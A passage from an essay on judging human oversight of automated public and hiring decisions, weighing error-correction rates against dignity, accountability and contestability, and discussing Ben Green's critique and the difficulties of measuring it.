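
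### What error counts leave out

Some people object that oversight has purposes other than correcting errors. A woman who loses her benefit may want a person to listen to her, even if the decision was right. She may also want to know who is responsible for it and be able to challenge it. These purposes are usually called dignity, accountability and contestability, and a correction rate measures none of them. The EU's GDPR recognises some of this. Where it allows an automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

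This is a good reason not to judge oversight by error counts alone, but it is a poor defence of Desk A. Its reviewers spend two minutes on a file and never speak to the claimant, so nobody gets a hearing. The agency could measure these other purposes separately by asking whether claimants understood the reasons for a decision, whether they could submit new evidence to someone with the power to change it, and whether a named official would be accountable for the result.

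The harder case is a review that treats people with respect but makes decisions less accurate. Suppose every claimant gets a sympathetic interview, and the interviewers introduce 45 more errors than they correct. Some claimants might accept a slightly higher risk of error in order to be heard. But the people who lose their rent money because of an error may not be the ones who valued the interview. The agency could avoid much of this conflict by offering an interview to anyone who wants to challenge a decision, instead of giving interviewers the power to change every decision.

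Accountability can also go wrong if the reviewer takes the blame for a system she had no real chance to correct. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues more broadly that people often can't do the job that oversight policies give them, so these policies create a false sense of security and help to legitimise faulty algorithms. He wants institutions to show that their proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

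One answer to Green is that such proof costs too much, particularly for small organisations. A company that makes 200 hiring decisions a year with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time will have about ten errors. If its reviewers correct seven of them, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. However diligent the company is, it can't get a precise figure from its own cases. Its supplier could test reviewers at many customers and pool the results, but that would only give an average across companies that may differ greatly.

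Another objection to outcome measures is that oversight depends too much on context. A result from a hospital may not hold in a benefits office, and last year's result may not hold for this year's AI. Langer, Lazar and Baum take this problem seriously, but it is at least as strong an objection to trusting a checklist. If the same training and stop button work in one office and fail in another, a regulator learns even less by confirming that they exist.

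Green's standard also raises a practical problem, because an agency can't measure how reviewers handle real cases before they have handled any. It could run the AI alongside its caseworkers for a few months, with reviewers checking the AI's decisions while the caseworkers' decisions still take effect. The agency would pay for the work twice during that period, but it would learn how often the caseworkers themselves are wrong, which it needs to know before it can demand that the AI and its reviewers do better.
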